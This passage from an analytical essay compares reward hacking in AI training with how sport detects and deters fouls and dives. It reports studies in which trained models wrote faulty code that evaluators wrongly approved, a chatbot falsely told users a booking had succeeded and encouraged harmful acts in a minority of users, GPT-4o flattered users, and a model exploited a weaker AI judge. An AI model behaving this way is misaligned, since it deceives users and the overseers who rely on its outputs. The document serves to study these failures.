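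Real people's approval shaped the hand's reward, so this case fits the biological definition more clearly than the reading experiment, where people tested the model only after training. Nothing suggests that the hand represented the viewers or their beliefs, as deception in the philosophical sense would require. The case shows that honest feedback can produce misleading behaviour, but OpenAI did not report how often this happened or how many people it fooled.

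### Measuring what people approve

Wen and colleagues did measure this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages, and a similar-sized coding model to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and a general one fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests.

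People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after this training. Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues calculated false positive rates only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the model's accuracy could not affect the comparison.

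| Task and reward | Change in human approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became little or no more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. Carelessness does not explain the result, because readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). The result also did not depend on a few gullible people, since between 71 and 90 per cent of the evaluators made more mistakes after the training.

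After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on running tests. For one problem, the original model wrote a clearly organised program that passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests, but a student caught its error on the first try. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set but passed every test the student wrote.

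To test whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a correct reward. This reward depended on choosing the right answer in the reading task and on passing all the tests in the programming task. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than under the flawed rewards.

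The comparison is more convincing for programming than for reading. Both programming rewards depended only on tests, so the main difference was how many tests a program had to pass. In the reading task, the correct reward ignored the model's argument, so the model had no reason to make its arguments persuasive. Readers often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. That run therefore cannot show what would happen if a well-informed evaluator judged the arguments too.

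The students came to believe that faulty programs worked, and the programs had features that training had reinforced. That fits the biological definition reasonably well, although the students' own approval did not feed back into training. We have no evidence that the model intended to mislead them. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity, which had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On their own model, it did barely better than guessing. The model may have had no internal representation of doing anything wrong, or the method may have been measuring the wrong signal.

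### Repeating the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll based their criticism on experiments as well as on inspecting the code. They first repeated the training with the general reward model, largely as it stood, and got the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98 per cent of questions. The original starting model already chose B 88.5 per cent of the time.

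One would expect this if the model could not see enough of the passage to answer. It loses no reward by guessing the same letter every time when the evaluator has no passage either, and it can still earn more by improving its arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and its evaluator the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50 per cent, the level of random guessing. With the passage available, finding the right answer seems to have been the easiest way to earn approval.

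They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test does not support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy fell almost to chance, but gains in reward no longer came with losses in accuracy. The newer model or the revised instructions must therefore have made some difference. The follow-up does show that the original result was fragile.

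The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they deliberately limited the evaluator's information because people with little time cannot check a long passage. That is a fair reason to give the evaluator less information, though withholding the whole passage is extreme. It is a weaker reason to withhold most of the passage from the model.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human judgements. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But if the same limits applied in the comparison run with the correct reward, they cannot easily explain why false positives rose so much more under the flawed reward. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence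 that training against a weak check makes errors harder for people to see, although nobody has shown how large the effect would be without these faults.

### Training on users' approval

People who use a chatbot also judge it, for instance by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when this feedback becomes the reward. They took an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training and trained it further on conversations with simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then talked to more users.

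In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. Over several rounds, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, or kept asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong. This closely resembles the hidden installation error in the theory by Lang and colleagues.

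In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. At first, Williams and colleagues had all the users reward the chatbot for encouraging them, and it learned to do so. They then made the test more realistic by having only a minority of users reward encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent did, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

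Two per cent of users can have this effect because the chatbot received a description of each user, so each group's approval could shape the replies to that group. If the chatbot had to give everyone the same reply, the disapproval of the other 98 per cent would outweigh their approval. The pitchers studied by Parsons and colleagues adapted to particular umpires in a similar way. A model judged by paid evaluators usually has no information about the particular evaluator, so it can exploit only errors that evaluators have in common.

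Training cannot reinforce a reply the model never tries. The original model behaved well in most of these settings, and the training method explored only by random sampling, so Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. They suggest that training reinforced small variations in harmless replies. A slightly more encouraging reply gets a better rating and becomes normal, after which a still more encouraging one is no longer rare. Training can therefore reach behaviour that the original model would almost never have produced.

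When the chatbot lies about a booking, it gives users a false belief and earns a higher rating, so the lie is deception under the biological definition. Encouraging someone's drug use is harmful, but it counts as deception only if it misleads them, for example by leaving out the dangers.

It is harder to say whether the chatbot also intended to deceive. Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied in the therapy setting. In this reasoning, the model almost always claimed to be serving the user's well-being, but it often showed a willingness to manipulate him for his supposed good, and in rare cases it gave an openly harmful motive. This is more evidence of intent than there was for the robot hand or the program-writing model. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply. Training had also distorted the model's reasoning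 to justify whatever had earned high ratings, even though the model had not written out its reasoning during training.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. The results show what training does when some users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users reward it. The same pattern appeared in several versions of Google's Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

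### A deployed chatbot and a newer model

Real users' ratings appear to have contributed to the failure of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

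OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It reported no experiment separating the effects of these changes, so its account of the ratings' contribution is its best judgement.

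Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Those users were poor judges of this fault because the model was doing what pleased them. Praise and validation can sustain a user's false beliefs, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that the model was trying to do this.

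Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the mechanism under more controlled conditions. They trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker AI system, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of this training, so they could compare the evaluator's approval with the model's accuracy throughout.

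The evaluator judged every solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. This averages out much of the random error but leaves any systematic error in place. Training for approval improved the model at first, from slightly below the evaluator's own accuracy of about 66 per cent to a peak of almost 73 per cent on problems outside the training set. After that, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the evaluator became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77 per cent.

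The evaluator in this experiment was a machine, and Kenton and colleagues did not test whether people would accept the same wrong solutions. Their results therefore support the biological account, with a machine as the receiver, but provide no evidence about intention. They show that a more capable model trained on complete problems can still learn to exploit its evaluator, which answers part of the objection to the reading experiment. Pairing the model with a critic that argued against its solutions largely prevented the decline. Without a critic, developers would need to stop training near the peak, but they could not locate it from the reward alone because the reward was still rising.

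## Whether closer watching deters players

Video review corrects many of a referee's clear mistakes, but it does not necessarily make players behave better. Comparing fouls before and after a change in officiating cannot show whether behavior improved, because the records include only the fouls that officials called.

### Why counts of called fouls mislead

Leaving aside wrong calls,

fouls called = fouls committed × share detected

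Suppose players commit 40 fouls a match and a lone referee catches half of them, so he calls 20. A second referee raises the share caught to 80 per cent. If players foul as often as before, calls rise to 32, which is the monitoring effect. If the extra referee also leads players to cut their fouls to 25, which is the deterrence effect, the number of calls stays at 20 even though players commit over a third fewer fouls.

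Calls can also fall because officials see less. *Criminals on the Field* (Janhuba and Čechová, 2017) describes a study by Kitchens of American football's National Football League, which moved one official from behind the defence to behind the offence for safety reasons. Penalties against the offence rose by 14 per cent, and penalties against the defence fell by 17 per cent. Defenders were probably not behaving better, but had one fewer official behind them to see their fouls.

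Developers face the same difficulty when they improve an evaluator. If the new evaluator catches more misleading answers than the old one did, the model may be producing more of them, fewer, or the same number.

### Extra referees in basketball and ice hockey

In 1984, the economists Robert McCormick and Robert Tollison tested Becker's theory of crime on college basketball, treating referees as the police. The Atlantic Coast Conference, a group of American universities, went from two referees to three at its 1979 tournament. McCormick and Tollison found that referees called about 30 per cent fewer fouls after the change. If three referees see more fouls than two do, players must have cut their fouls by even more.

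Hutchinson and Yates (2007) corrected an error in this result in *Crime on the Court*, which Janhuba and Čechová trace to a coding mistake. McCormick and Tollison (2007) replied in *Crime on the Court, Another Look*, and their corrected results still showed some deterrence. But the study compared tournaments before and after 1979, so it is hard to separate the effect of the third referee from the effects of other changes in college basketball.

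The National Hockey League (NHL) came closer to running an experiment in 1998–99, when each team played 20 games with two referees and the rest with one, assigned essentially at random. Levitt (2002), in *Testing the Economic Model of Crime*, found little evidence that players broke the rules less with two referees. But the second referee had hardly changed the chance of punishment, so Levitt concluded that the experiment was of limited use for testing deterrence.

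*And a Hockey Game Broke Out* (Heckelman and Yates, 2003) studied the following season, when more games had two referees, and found that the extra referee increased enforcement but did not significantly deter players. According to Janhuba and Čechová, the paper concluded that players may break rules on impulse. Levitt also found that behaviour changed little, but his explanation is that players had almost nothing new to respond to.

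Neither paper could detect slow adjustment, because both compared games within a single season. *Learning to Play Nice* (Ahn, Janssen and colleagues, 2005) covered nine seasons and found that penalties fell from about 20 minutes per team per game in 1994–95 to about 15 in 2002–03. The fall came from changes in who was on the teams, not from individual players changing their behaviour.

Hockey teams used to employ "goons", players whose main job was to rough up opponents who had fouled a team-mate. Once games had two referees, teams had less need for this private enforcement, and the referees penalised it more often. Goons' salaries fell after the change, as Ahn and colleagues had predicted. Penalties also declined over a long period, but there is no comparison league, so other causes may have contributed. Still, the evidence suggests how a league could become cleaner without individual players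 changing how they play.

Ahn and colleagues also give a reason why a modest increase in detection may achieve nothing. In their model of a hockey game, a team whose opponents have stopped retaliating gains by fouling as long as its chance of being caught is below two-thirds. Raising that chance from 40 to 60 per cent would increase penalties by half without reducing fouling. The two-thirds figure comes from payoffs they assumed, but real players could have a similar threshold at some level.

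### Video review in two German divisions

VAR makes it possible to avoid the counting problem, because the referee must decide before the video assistant can intervene. Trestcov (2022), in *Compliance Behavior under Surveillance*, used this to separate monitoring from deterrence. The Bundesliga adopted VAR in 2017/18, and Germany's second division, the 2. Bundesliga, adopted it in 2019/20. Trestcov compared how the two divisions changed over the three seasons from 2015/16. If both would have changed by the same amount without VAR, any extra change in the Bundesliga is the effect of VAR. That assumption is supported by the fairly steady gap between the divisions before 2017.

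He estimated the monitoring effect from the VAR's corrections. In 2017/18, Bundesliga referees initially gave 77 penalties. After VAR interventions, they cancelled 9 of these and added 25 that they had missed. If the final decisions were right, VAR raised the number of penalty fouls detected from 68 to 93, or by 37 per cent. For severe fouls, the increase was 13 per cent.

To measure deterrence, Trestcov counted only the referees' initial decisions. If referees judged as they had before VAR, any fall in those decisions must come from players fouling less. He reports that penalty fouls fell by 32 per cent and severe fouls (those that brought a card) by 28 per cent. The final decisions alone would have hidden the fall in penalty fouls, because referees ended up awarding more penalties with VAR than without it.

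The 32 per cent is hard to reconcile with his own results. For players who had already played at least 12 VAR matches, they show a drop of 0.031 penalty fouls against a Bundesliga average of 0.30, or about 10 per cent. The same calculation gives a statistically insignificant rise of 0.011 for VAR matches in general, and subtracting that rise from the drop leaves a fall of about 7 per cent.

Even this smaller figure is less certain than it looks. Trestcov had no record of which second-division players gave away penalties, so he assigned each team's total to everyone who played. One penalty therefore appears in his data a dozen times or more. His margins of error account for repeated observations of the same player, but not for teammates being assigned the same penalty.

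Penalty fouls began to fall only after about 12 matches, whereas severe fouls fell at once. Trestcov suggests that players saw immediately that video would expose violent conduct, but took longer to learn that it would catch fouls in the penalty area, where even a replay can miss a soft hold. Defenders may also find it harder to restrain themselves close to goal. However, he seems to have chosen the 12-match cutoff after seeing where the graph dipped. His data also include only one season with VAR, so anything else that reduced Bundesliga penalties later that season would look like the effect of players learning.

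Trestcov also found that players who had conceded a penalty through video review went on to concede 0.052 fewer per match, on top of the general effect. Most of that drop can't be a change in behaviour, because the average Bundesliga player conceded only about 0.01 penalties per match to begin with. The method compares a player's matches after he was caught with his earlier ones, which include the foul that got him caught. A player who concedes one penalty in 20 matches and then none appears to improve by 0.05 per match, even if his behaviour hasn't changed. Players did not measurably improve after the VAR caught a team-mate.

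The carry-over to other competitions is more persuasive. The Champions League and Europa League, where clubs from different countries meet, had no VAR during these seasons. Germany, Italy and Portugal had it at home from 2017/18. After that, players from those three leagues committed about 0.13 fewer fouls per match in the European competitions than would otherwise be expected, and 0.21 fewer once they had played 20 matches with VAR. Trestcov puts the fall at 15 to 20 per cent. He thinks players may find it hard to switch between a careful style at home and an aggressive one abroad. If so, they took their restraint into matches without video review, which is the opposite of displacement. But these were mostly ordinary fouls, which the VAR could not have reviewed at home either. Some other change in the three leagues, such as stricter refereeing or different coaching, could have had the same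 effect.

### Whether the referees changed too

The deterrence estimate depends on referees making the same initial decisions with a VAR as they would alone. The protocol requires this, but a referee who is unsure about a fall in the penalty area has a good reason to let play continue, because the VAR can prompt a review if he is wrong.

This would distort both of Trestcov's estimates. Suppose that in 2017/18 referees left to the VAR ten real penalties that they would once have given themselves. Without this change, they would have given 78 penalties themselves and the VAR would have added 15, so the monitoring effect would have been 19 per cent instead of 37. The ten missing initial decisions would also have looked like fouls that players had decided not to commit.

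Trestcov checked for this in the second division by comparing referees who had already worked with VAR in the Bundesliga with those who had not. The experienced group gave 0.04 more penalties, a difference that was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from about 0.31 fewer to 0.39 more, and the average in that division was only 0.24, so the check could not have ruled out that experienced referees had stopped giving penalties altogether, and it could not have detected a shift of 0.03. It also covered matches without VAR, in which a referee has nobody to leave the decision to.

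English data suggest that referees may adapt. *When technology meets judgment* (Johansen, Byrkjedal and colleagues, 2026) compares the Premier League before VAR, in 2018/19, and with it, in 2023/24. The control was the second-tier Championship, which had no VAR in either season. Relative to the Championship, the Premier League gained 0.07 penalties, 0.07 red cards and 0.37 yellow cards per match. The VAR did not review ordinary yellow cards, so it could not have added them directly. Referees may have become stricter under scrutiny, though players may also have fouled more.

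The yellow-card result is tentative, as Johansen and colleagues acknowledge, because yellow cards were already following different trends in the two divisions before VAR. The penalty result is weaker than they suggest. Penalties in the Premier League barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28 per match, and most of the gap between the divisions opened because penalties fell in the Championship. The margins of error are also too narrow, because the calculation treats the variation between teams' season averages as the variation between matches. The correct margin for penalties is at least six times as wide, so the difference could be due to chance.

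### What other leagues show

If VAR deterred fouls as strongly as Trestcov reports, the effect should be visible elsewhere. Dendir (2026) looked for it in more than 15,000 matches from the top divisions of four major European leagues, using their different VAR adoption dates. Of ten match statistics, only offsides changed consistently, falling by between 0.5 and 1.2 per match. Dendir concluded that VAR has little effect on basic play. Because he used ordinary match statistics, he cannot rule out that VAR caught more offences while players committed fewer, leaving the totals unchanged. But this is a poor explanation for the lack of a consistent change in fouls overall, because the VAR adds few fouls to the count.

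Simple comparisons of seasons before and after VAR often look more impressive. *Evaluating the Impact of Video Assistant Referee Implementation in Football* (Akdağ, Işın and colleagues, 2025) found that fouls in Turkey's top division fell from 31.8 to 26.2 per match after VAR arrived, while penalties rose from 0.32 to 0.42. We would expect both changes if VAR caught more penalty fouls and deterred players. But the study had no comparison league, and fouls continued to fall in each of the four seasons after VAR arrived. Akdağ and colleagues interpret this continued fall as players adapting over the long term, though it could equally be a trend in how Turkish teams play or how referees apply the rules.

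Figures from Italy's Serie A allow a rough version of Trestcov's calculation. In 2017/18, the league's first season with VAR, referees awarded 126 penalties, compared with 132 the year before, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Var, il bilancio del primo anno in Serie A*. Video review added 35 penalties and removed 18, so referees must have given about 109 at first. That is 17 per cent fewer than the year before, though a difference of this size between two seasons could easily be chance.

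The timing in Italy also resembles the delay in Germany. Calciomercato's *The VAR Effect* reported that penalties in the first five rounds with VAR were 63 per cent above the average of the previous four seasons. By the end of the season, the total was slightly below the previous year's. The next season, referees had given 45 penalties after 17 rounds, compared with 70 at the same stage of the first VAR season, according to Football Italia's *Big drop in Serie A spot-kicks*. Defenders may have learned to commit fewer fouls, but referees and VARs were learning their jobs over the same period, and their decisions also affected these totals.

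### Fouls are not dives

All of these studies measure fouls, cards or penalties rather than diving, and a successful dive is recorded as a foul by the defender. If attackers dived less because of VAR, referees would be tricked into giving fewer penalties, and Trestcov's method would attribute the drop to defenders fouling less.

The number of yellow cards for simulation is the nearest thing to a direct measure. FIGC, the Italian football federation, published figures for Serie A's last season without VAR and its first with it. Sky Sport's *Serie A 2019 2020, le statistiche del Var* (2019) reported a later comparison, and SportsLens' *The Dark Art of Diving and VAR* gives numbers for the Premier League.

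| League and period | VAR in use | Simulation bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Serie A, 2016/17 | No | 34 |
| Serie A, 2017/18 | Yes | 22 |
| Serie A, 2018/19, to November | Yes | 4 |
| Serie A, 2019/20, to November | Yes | 11 |
| Premier League, 2010s | No, until 2019/20 | About 25 a season |
| Premier League, just over 200 matches from March 2020 | Yes | 2 |

The fall from 34 to 22 is what VAR's supporters would hope for, but with numbers this small it may be chance. The later rise from 4 to 11 happened with VAR already in place, in an autumn when Serie A referees were showing more cards of every kind. In England, the old rate would have produced about 13 bookings in 200 matches, so a total of 2 is a real drop. SportsLens points out that players may have nearly stopped diving, or referees may have stopped booking divers and left doubtful falls to the VAR. Most of those matches also took place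 in empty stadiums.

Bookings are a poor guide to how often players dive, because they depend on how many dives referees recognise and choose to punish. Referees booked none of the divers in the matches that David and colleagues studied. If referees normally punish so few dives, bookings could halve or double while the number of dives stayed the same.

Nazarudin, Abdul Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *VAR consultation patterns and their association with fouls and misconduct*, found more simulation where referees used VAR often. This doesn't show whether VAR deters simulation, because the study had no seasons without VAR. The group with frequent consultations also averaged 72 yellow cards, which is too many for a single match, so the figures look like totals for individual referees. Referees who took charge of more matches would then have both more VAR consultations and more simulation.

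A better test would repeat the work of David and colleagues on matches from before and after VAR, with several observers who did not know which season they were watching. Without such a test, we have only the impressions of people in the game. In February 2026, Roberto Rosetti, refereeing director of UEFA, European football's governing body, said exaggeration after slight contact was "very difficult" for referees to judge in real time. UEFA's *Roberto Rosetti outlines key refereeing priorities ahead of knockout phase* called such exaggeration a growing problem. StatsBomb had argued in 2019 that video might deal with players who fall untouched but would probably not settle cases where there is contact. VAR may therefore have discouraged the most blatant dives but done little about the rest, though nobody has counted either kind.

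### Punishing the deception itself

Sports can also punish deception directly, during the match or afterwards. The FA's two-match ban for Oumar Niasse was a punishment of the second kind. It had a weakness that the payoff condition brings out. The FA's charge covered only successful deception, so a player risked a ban only if the dive worked. Both the gain and the ban therefore depend on fooling the referee, and the chance of doing so cancels out. If nothing else is at stake, a dive for a penalty pays unless

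chance of a ban after a successful dive × cost of the ban > 0.78 goals

Even if a ban were certain, missing two matches would hurt the team that much only if the player were worth at least 0.39 goals per match more than his replacement, and few players are. The ban may still deter him, because he also loses matches and reputation, which he may care about more than his team does.

Italy has considered returning to punishment after the match. According to Particle News' *AIA Rules VAR Erred on Milan Penalty, Eyes Crackdown on Simulation*, the idea came up after a match between Milan and Fiorentina. When Milan's Santiago Giménez fell, the referee let play continue, then gave a penalty after the VAR sent him to the screen. Andrea De Marco of the Italian referees' association later said that the first decision should have stood and criticised Giménez for accentuating his fall, an exaggeration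 that closer watching had rewarded with a penalty.

The NBA began punishing flops after games in 2012, with a warning for a player's first offence of the season, a $5,000 fine for the second and larger fines after that. A $5,000 fine is a thousandth of the salary of a player earning $5 million a year, and his team keeps whatever the flop won. In 2023/24, the league added a penalty in the game the player is trying to influence, a technical foul that gives the opponents one free throw. Players make a little under four in five of these, so each punished flop now gives the opponents about 0.8 points on average.

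American college basketball introduced a similar technical foul for men's games, and Defector's *College basketball's new anti-flopping rules seem to be working* covers its first months. In the first three weeks, officials called more than one flop for every three games. By January, they were calling one for every eight games, and on a later weekend one for every fifteen. Offensive fouls, the call that a flopping defender usually wants, were about 10 per cent below the average of the previous four seasons.

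Players may well have flopped less, since fewer successful flops would mean fewer offensive fouls. But officials had at first penalised many falls that were not flops, and critics attacked them for it. The officials may then have become more cautious about calling flops, and less willing to call an offensive foul when a defender fell. That reluctance would reduce offensive fouls even if players flopped as often as before.

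A league can also stop rewarding the behaviour without adding any punishment. In 2021–22, the NBA told officials not to award fouls for what it called non-basketball moves, such as a shooter jumping sideways into a defender or hooking his arm. Players had often won fouls this way the season before, Sullivan writes in *Hook, Kick, and Veer*. The change suits these moves because officials can see them without judging whether a player is pretending. Jay Bilas, a commentator who disliked the college rule, told officials not to reward flops with a foul either, but that works only when the official can tell that the fall is fake.

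### Certainty and severity

The evidence from sport doesn't show whether the chance of punishment or its severity deters players more, because none of these studies varied the punishment while keeping the chance of detection the same.

Janhuba and Čechová come closest. They studied American college football in 2014 and 2015, as its top level moved from seven officials to eight. Officials called more penalties overall, mainly against the offence in the area that the new official watched, so better detection outweighed any deterrence. But there were signs that the extra official deterred fouls that carry severe punishments. For milder fouls, there was evidence of deterrence only among fairly strong teams, which may be better at adapting their play.

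The payoff condition predicts this pattern. If an extra official raises the chance of being caught by ten percentage points, the average penalty per foul rises by a tenth of the full penalty. That is an extra half a yard for a 5-yard penalty and an extra yard and a half for a 15-yard one. Better detection therefore achieves little where the punishment is trivial. The finding still needs to be replicated, though, because the 2015 data covered only the first seven weeks of the season.

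Players respond to what they believe their chance of being caught is, and they need time to notice when it changes. That would explain why Trestcov found a delay, and why hockey players hardly adjusted when some of their games had one referee and others had two. It also means that deterrence could fade if officials intervene less. 9colonne's *Football Serie A VAR two matchdays without an on field review* reported that Serie A referees had not gone to the screen once by late in the second round of 2026/27, compared with four times at the same stage a year earlier. The VARs were still checking incidents, but players judging by what they saw on the pitch could easily conclude that the checks had stopped.

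## Where offending moves when only part of the game is reviewed

The VAR can recommend a penalty for a hold that the referee missed, but not a free kick in midfield. Players may therefore choose to foul where the VAR can't intervene. If closer watching moves offences elsewhere, an effect called displacement, it reduces offending by less than the figures for the watched area suggest. The argument from sport to AI training assumes that some displacement happens. Many people in football complain about it, but very few have measured it.

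### Telling displacement from a general rise

Suppose defenders and attackers each commit ten holding offences per match at corners. The league then starts reviewing holding by defenders only.

| What happens next | Holding by defenders (reviewed) | Holding by attackers (not reviewed) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | 10 |
| Deterrence without displacement | 6 | 10 |
| Deterrence with displacement | 6 | 13 |
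| General rise | 13 | 13 |

With displacement, three of the four offences that review prevented among defenders reappear among attackers. More holding by attackers doesn't by itself prove displacement, because a general rise in holding produces the same 13. Researchers would also have to find less holding by defenders and check that a similar league without review had not changed in the same way. They would need to count offences from recordings rather than from referees' decisions.

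Hardly anyone has made such counts. In the football cases below, "measured" means someone counted the behaviour before and after a change, "reported" means officials or journalists say it has grown, and "alleged" means someone has inferred it from the incentives.

### An umpire changes position

In 2010 the NFL moved one of its seven officials, the umpire, from behind the defence to behind the offence, gaining a view of one area and losing a view of another. *Identifying Changes in the Spatial Distribution of Crime* (Kitchens, 2014) compared the seasons before and after the move. After it, officials called about 20 per cent more holding by the offence and fewer penalties against defensive linemen, while the total number of penalties stayed the same.

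Kitchens measured a shift in where officials called fouls, which can happen without a shift in where players committed them. Suppose each side commits 100 fouls. Before the move, officials catch 50 per cent of the offence's fouls and 60 per cent of the defence's, and afterwards the two rates swap. Calls against the offence rise from 50 to 60, calls against the defence fall from 60 to 50, and the total stays at 110, although no player has changed his behaviour.

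Now suppose the defenders notice that they are watched less closely and commit 120 fouls instead of 100. Officials catch half of them, or 60, the same number as before the move. The records would show no change on that side even though fouls had risen by a fifth. Displacement is hard to find in official statistics because offences move to places where officials catch fewer of them.

Kitchens treated the change in calls as evidence about detection and inferred that NFL officials catch roughly 60 per cent of offences. College football later made a cleaner change when it added an eighth official. Janhuba and Čechová point out that this official stood where the NFL umpire had moved to, while the college umpire kept his old position, so no area lost an observer.

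### Holding at corners

At a corner, the VAR can recommend a penalty when a defender holds an attacker, but it does not normally review holding by an attacker, for which the correct decision is a free kick. A column in World Soccer (2026) argued that attackers therefore have "carte blanche to wrestle and grapple". It described a penalty that Manchester United won at Fulham after Calvin Bassey wrestled Mason Mount to the ground. Six feet away, United's Luke Shaw was doing much the same to Fulham's Rodrigo Muniz, and nobody punished him.

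The column overstates the gap. IFAB's *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* lets the VAR check for a foul by the attacking side in the build-up to a goal or a penalty, so officials might have considered Shaw's hold if they had treated it as part of the build-up. Attackers do lose goals this way. In May 2026, West Ham's Callum Wilson scored in the 95th minute to equalise against Arsenal, the league leaders, but more than four minutes later the referee disallowed the goal for a foul on Arsenal's goalkeeper. Cyprus Mail's *Premier League's six-yard battles test limits of the laws* (2026) noted that the replays showed offences by players on both sides.

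It is also unclear why VAR would lead attackers to hold more, since it did not make their holding any less likely to be punished. But VAR may have made holding more useful, because a defender who grabs back now risks a penalty that the referee alone would have missed.

IFAB's *VAR – attacking team offence before the ball is in play* refers to a "growing trend" of attackers deliberately fouling defenders before the kick. But the English figures look more like a general rise in offending than a shift to offences the VAR doesn't review. According to Sky Sports' *Why has Premier League seen influx of holding and grappling at set-pieces*, referees had given seven penalties for holding at set pieces by the 28th round of the 2025/26 season, compared with four at the same stage a year earlier. Those penalties punish defenders, whose holding the VAR does review, and Sky Sports also thought that defenders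 were holding more. The increase in penalties is weak evidence either way, because Howard Webb, the head of English refereeing, had announced before the season that officials would be somewhat stricter.

The timing and the differences between leagues also suggest that VAR is not the main cause. The Premier League had used VAR for six seasons before holding became its dominant controversy. All five of Europe's leading leagues use VAR, yet the BBC's *How can football's lawmakers fix the corner chaos?* found that the share of goals from set pieces ranged from 17 per cent in France to 27 per cent in England. England's referees give a penalty for holding only if it is "clear, impactful and sustained", and its VARs intervene less often than those elsewhere. The Irish Examiner's *Law changes for the new Premier League season* puts the rate at 0.28 interventions per match, against 0.51 in the Champions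 League. A general tolerance of holding would encourage both sides to do it.

There are therefore reports that holding by attackers has increased, but VAR is only alleged to be the cause. Ian Maxwell, chief executive of the Scottish FA, was not even sure that the behaviour was getting worse.

IFAB has nevertheless begun to let the VAR review more fouls committed before a corner is taken. Before the 2026 World Cup, the VAR could act on such a foul only if it continued as the player took the kick, or if it was a red-card offence such as a punch. On 31 May, IFAB (2026) announced that the VAR at the World Cup could also act on an attacker's foul before the kick if it directly affected a goal, a penalty or a card. Other competitions can now apply to try this, and the Premier League has adopted it for 2026/27.

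The new punishment is mild. If the attacker fouled before the kick and then let go, his team loses the goal but retakes the corner, and he may get a card. The defending side gets a free kick only if the foul continued after the kick. In terms of the payoff condition, the trial lowers the chance of gaining from an early hold but adds little punishment, so attackers may learn to hold early and release before the kick.

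### Contact as insurance

Under IFAB's protocol, officials should use slow motion for facts, such as the point of contact, and normal speed to judge the intensity of a challenge. They can usually tell from a replay whether a defender touched an attacker, but they are much less able to tell whether the touch made him fall.

This gives a player who means to go down a reason to find some contact first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fall in the penalty area persuades the referee one time in five, with or without a slight touch. If video review overturns 90 per cent of the penalties given for untouched falls, but only 10 per cent of those given after a touch, the success rate drops from 20 per cent to 2 per cent for untouched falls and to 18 per cent for falls after a touch. An attacker who might once have dived anywhere in the area would do better to wait for a defender's leg, or to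 leave his own where the defender will hit it.

A decision early in the 2026/27 season shows that a penalty for slight contact can survive review. Liverpool's goalkeeper, Alisson, made contact with Nottingham Forest's Williams, and the referee gave a penalty. According to the Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Match Round 2 decisions* (2026), the league's Key Match Incidents panel, which votes on such decisions afterwards, decided by three votes to two that there had been no foul, but by five to nil that the VAR was right to leave the penalty alone. The panel considered the contact too slight for a penalty, but the referee's mistake not clear enough to correct. The decision is not evidence that Williams sought or exaggerated the contact.

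Contact does not help an attacker who fails to convince the referee initially. When Leeds' Pascal Struijk went down in a match against Sunderland, the defender Luke O'Nien had his hands on Struijk's neck and shoulders. The referee did not give a foul, and the VAR did not intervene. Sky Sports thought most commentators would have wanted an intervention, but the VAR may have doubted whether the contact was enough to bring Struijk down. Because the bar for intervention is high, the referee's original decision tends to stand, so a player still needs a fall that convinces the referee at full speed.

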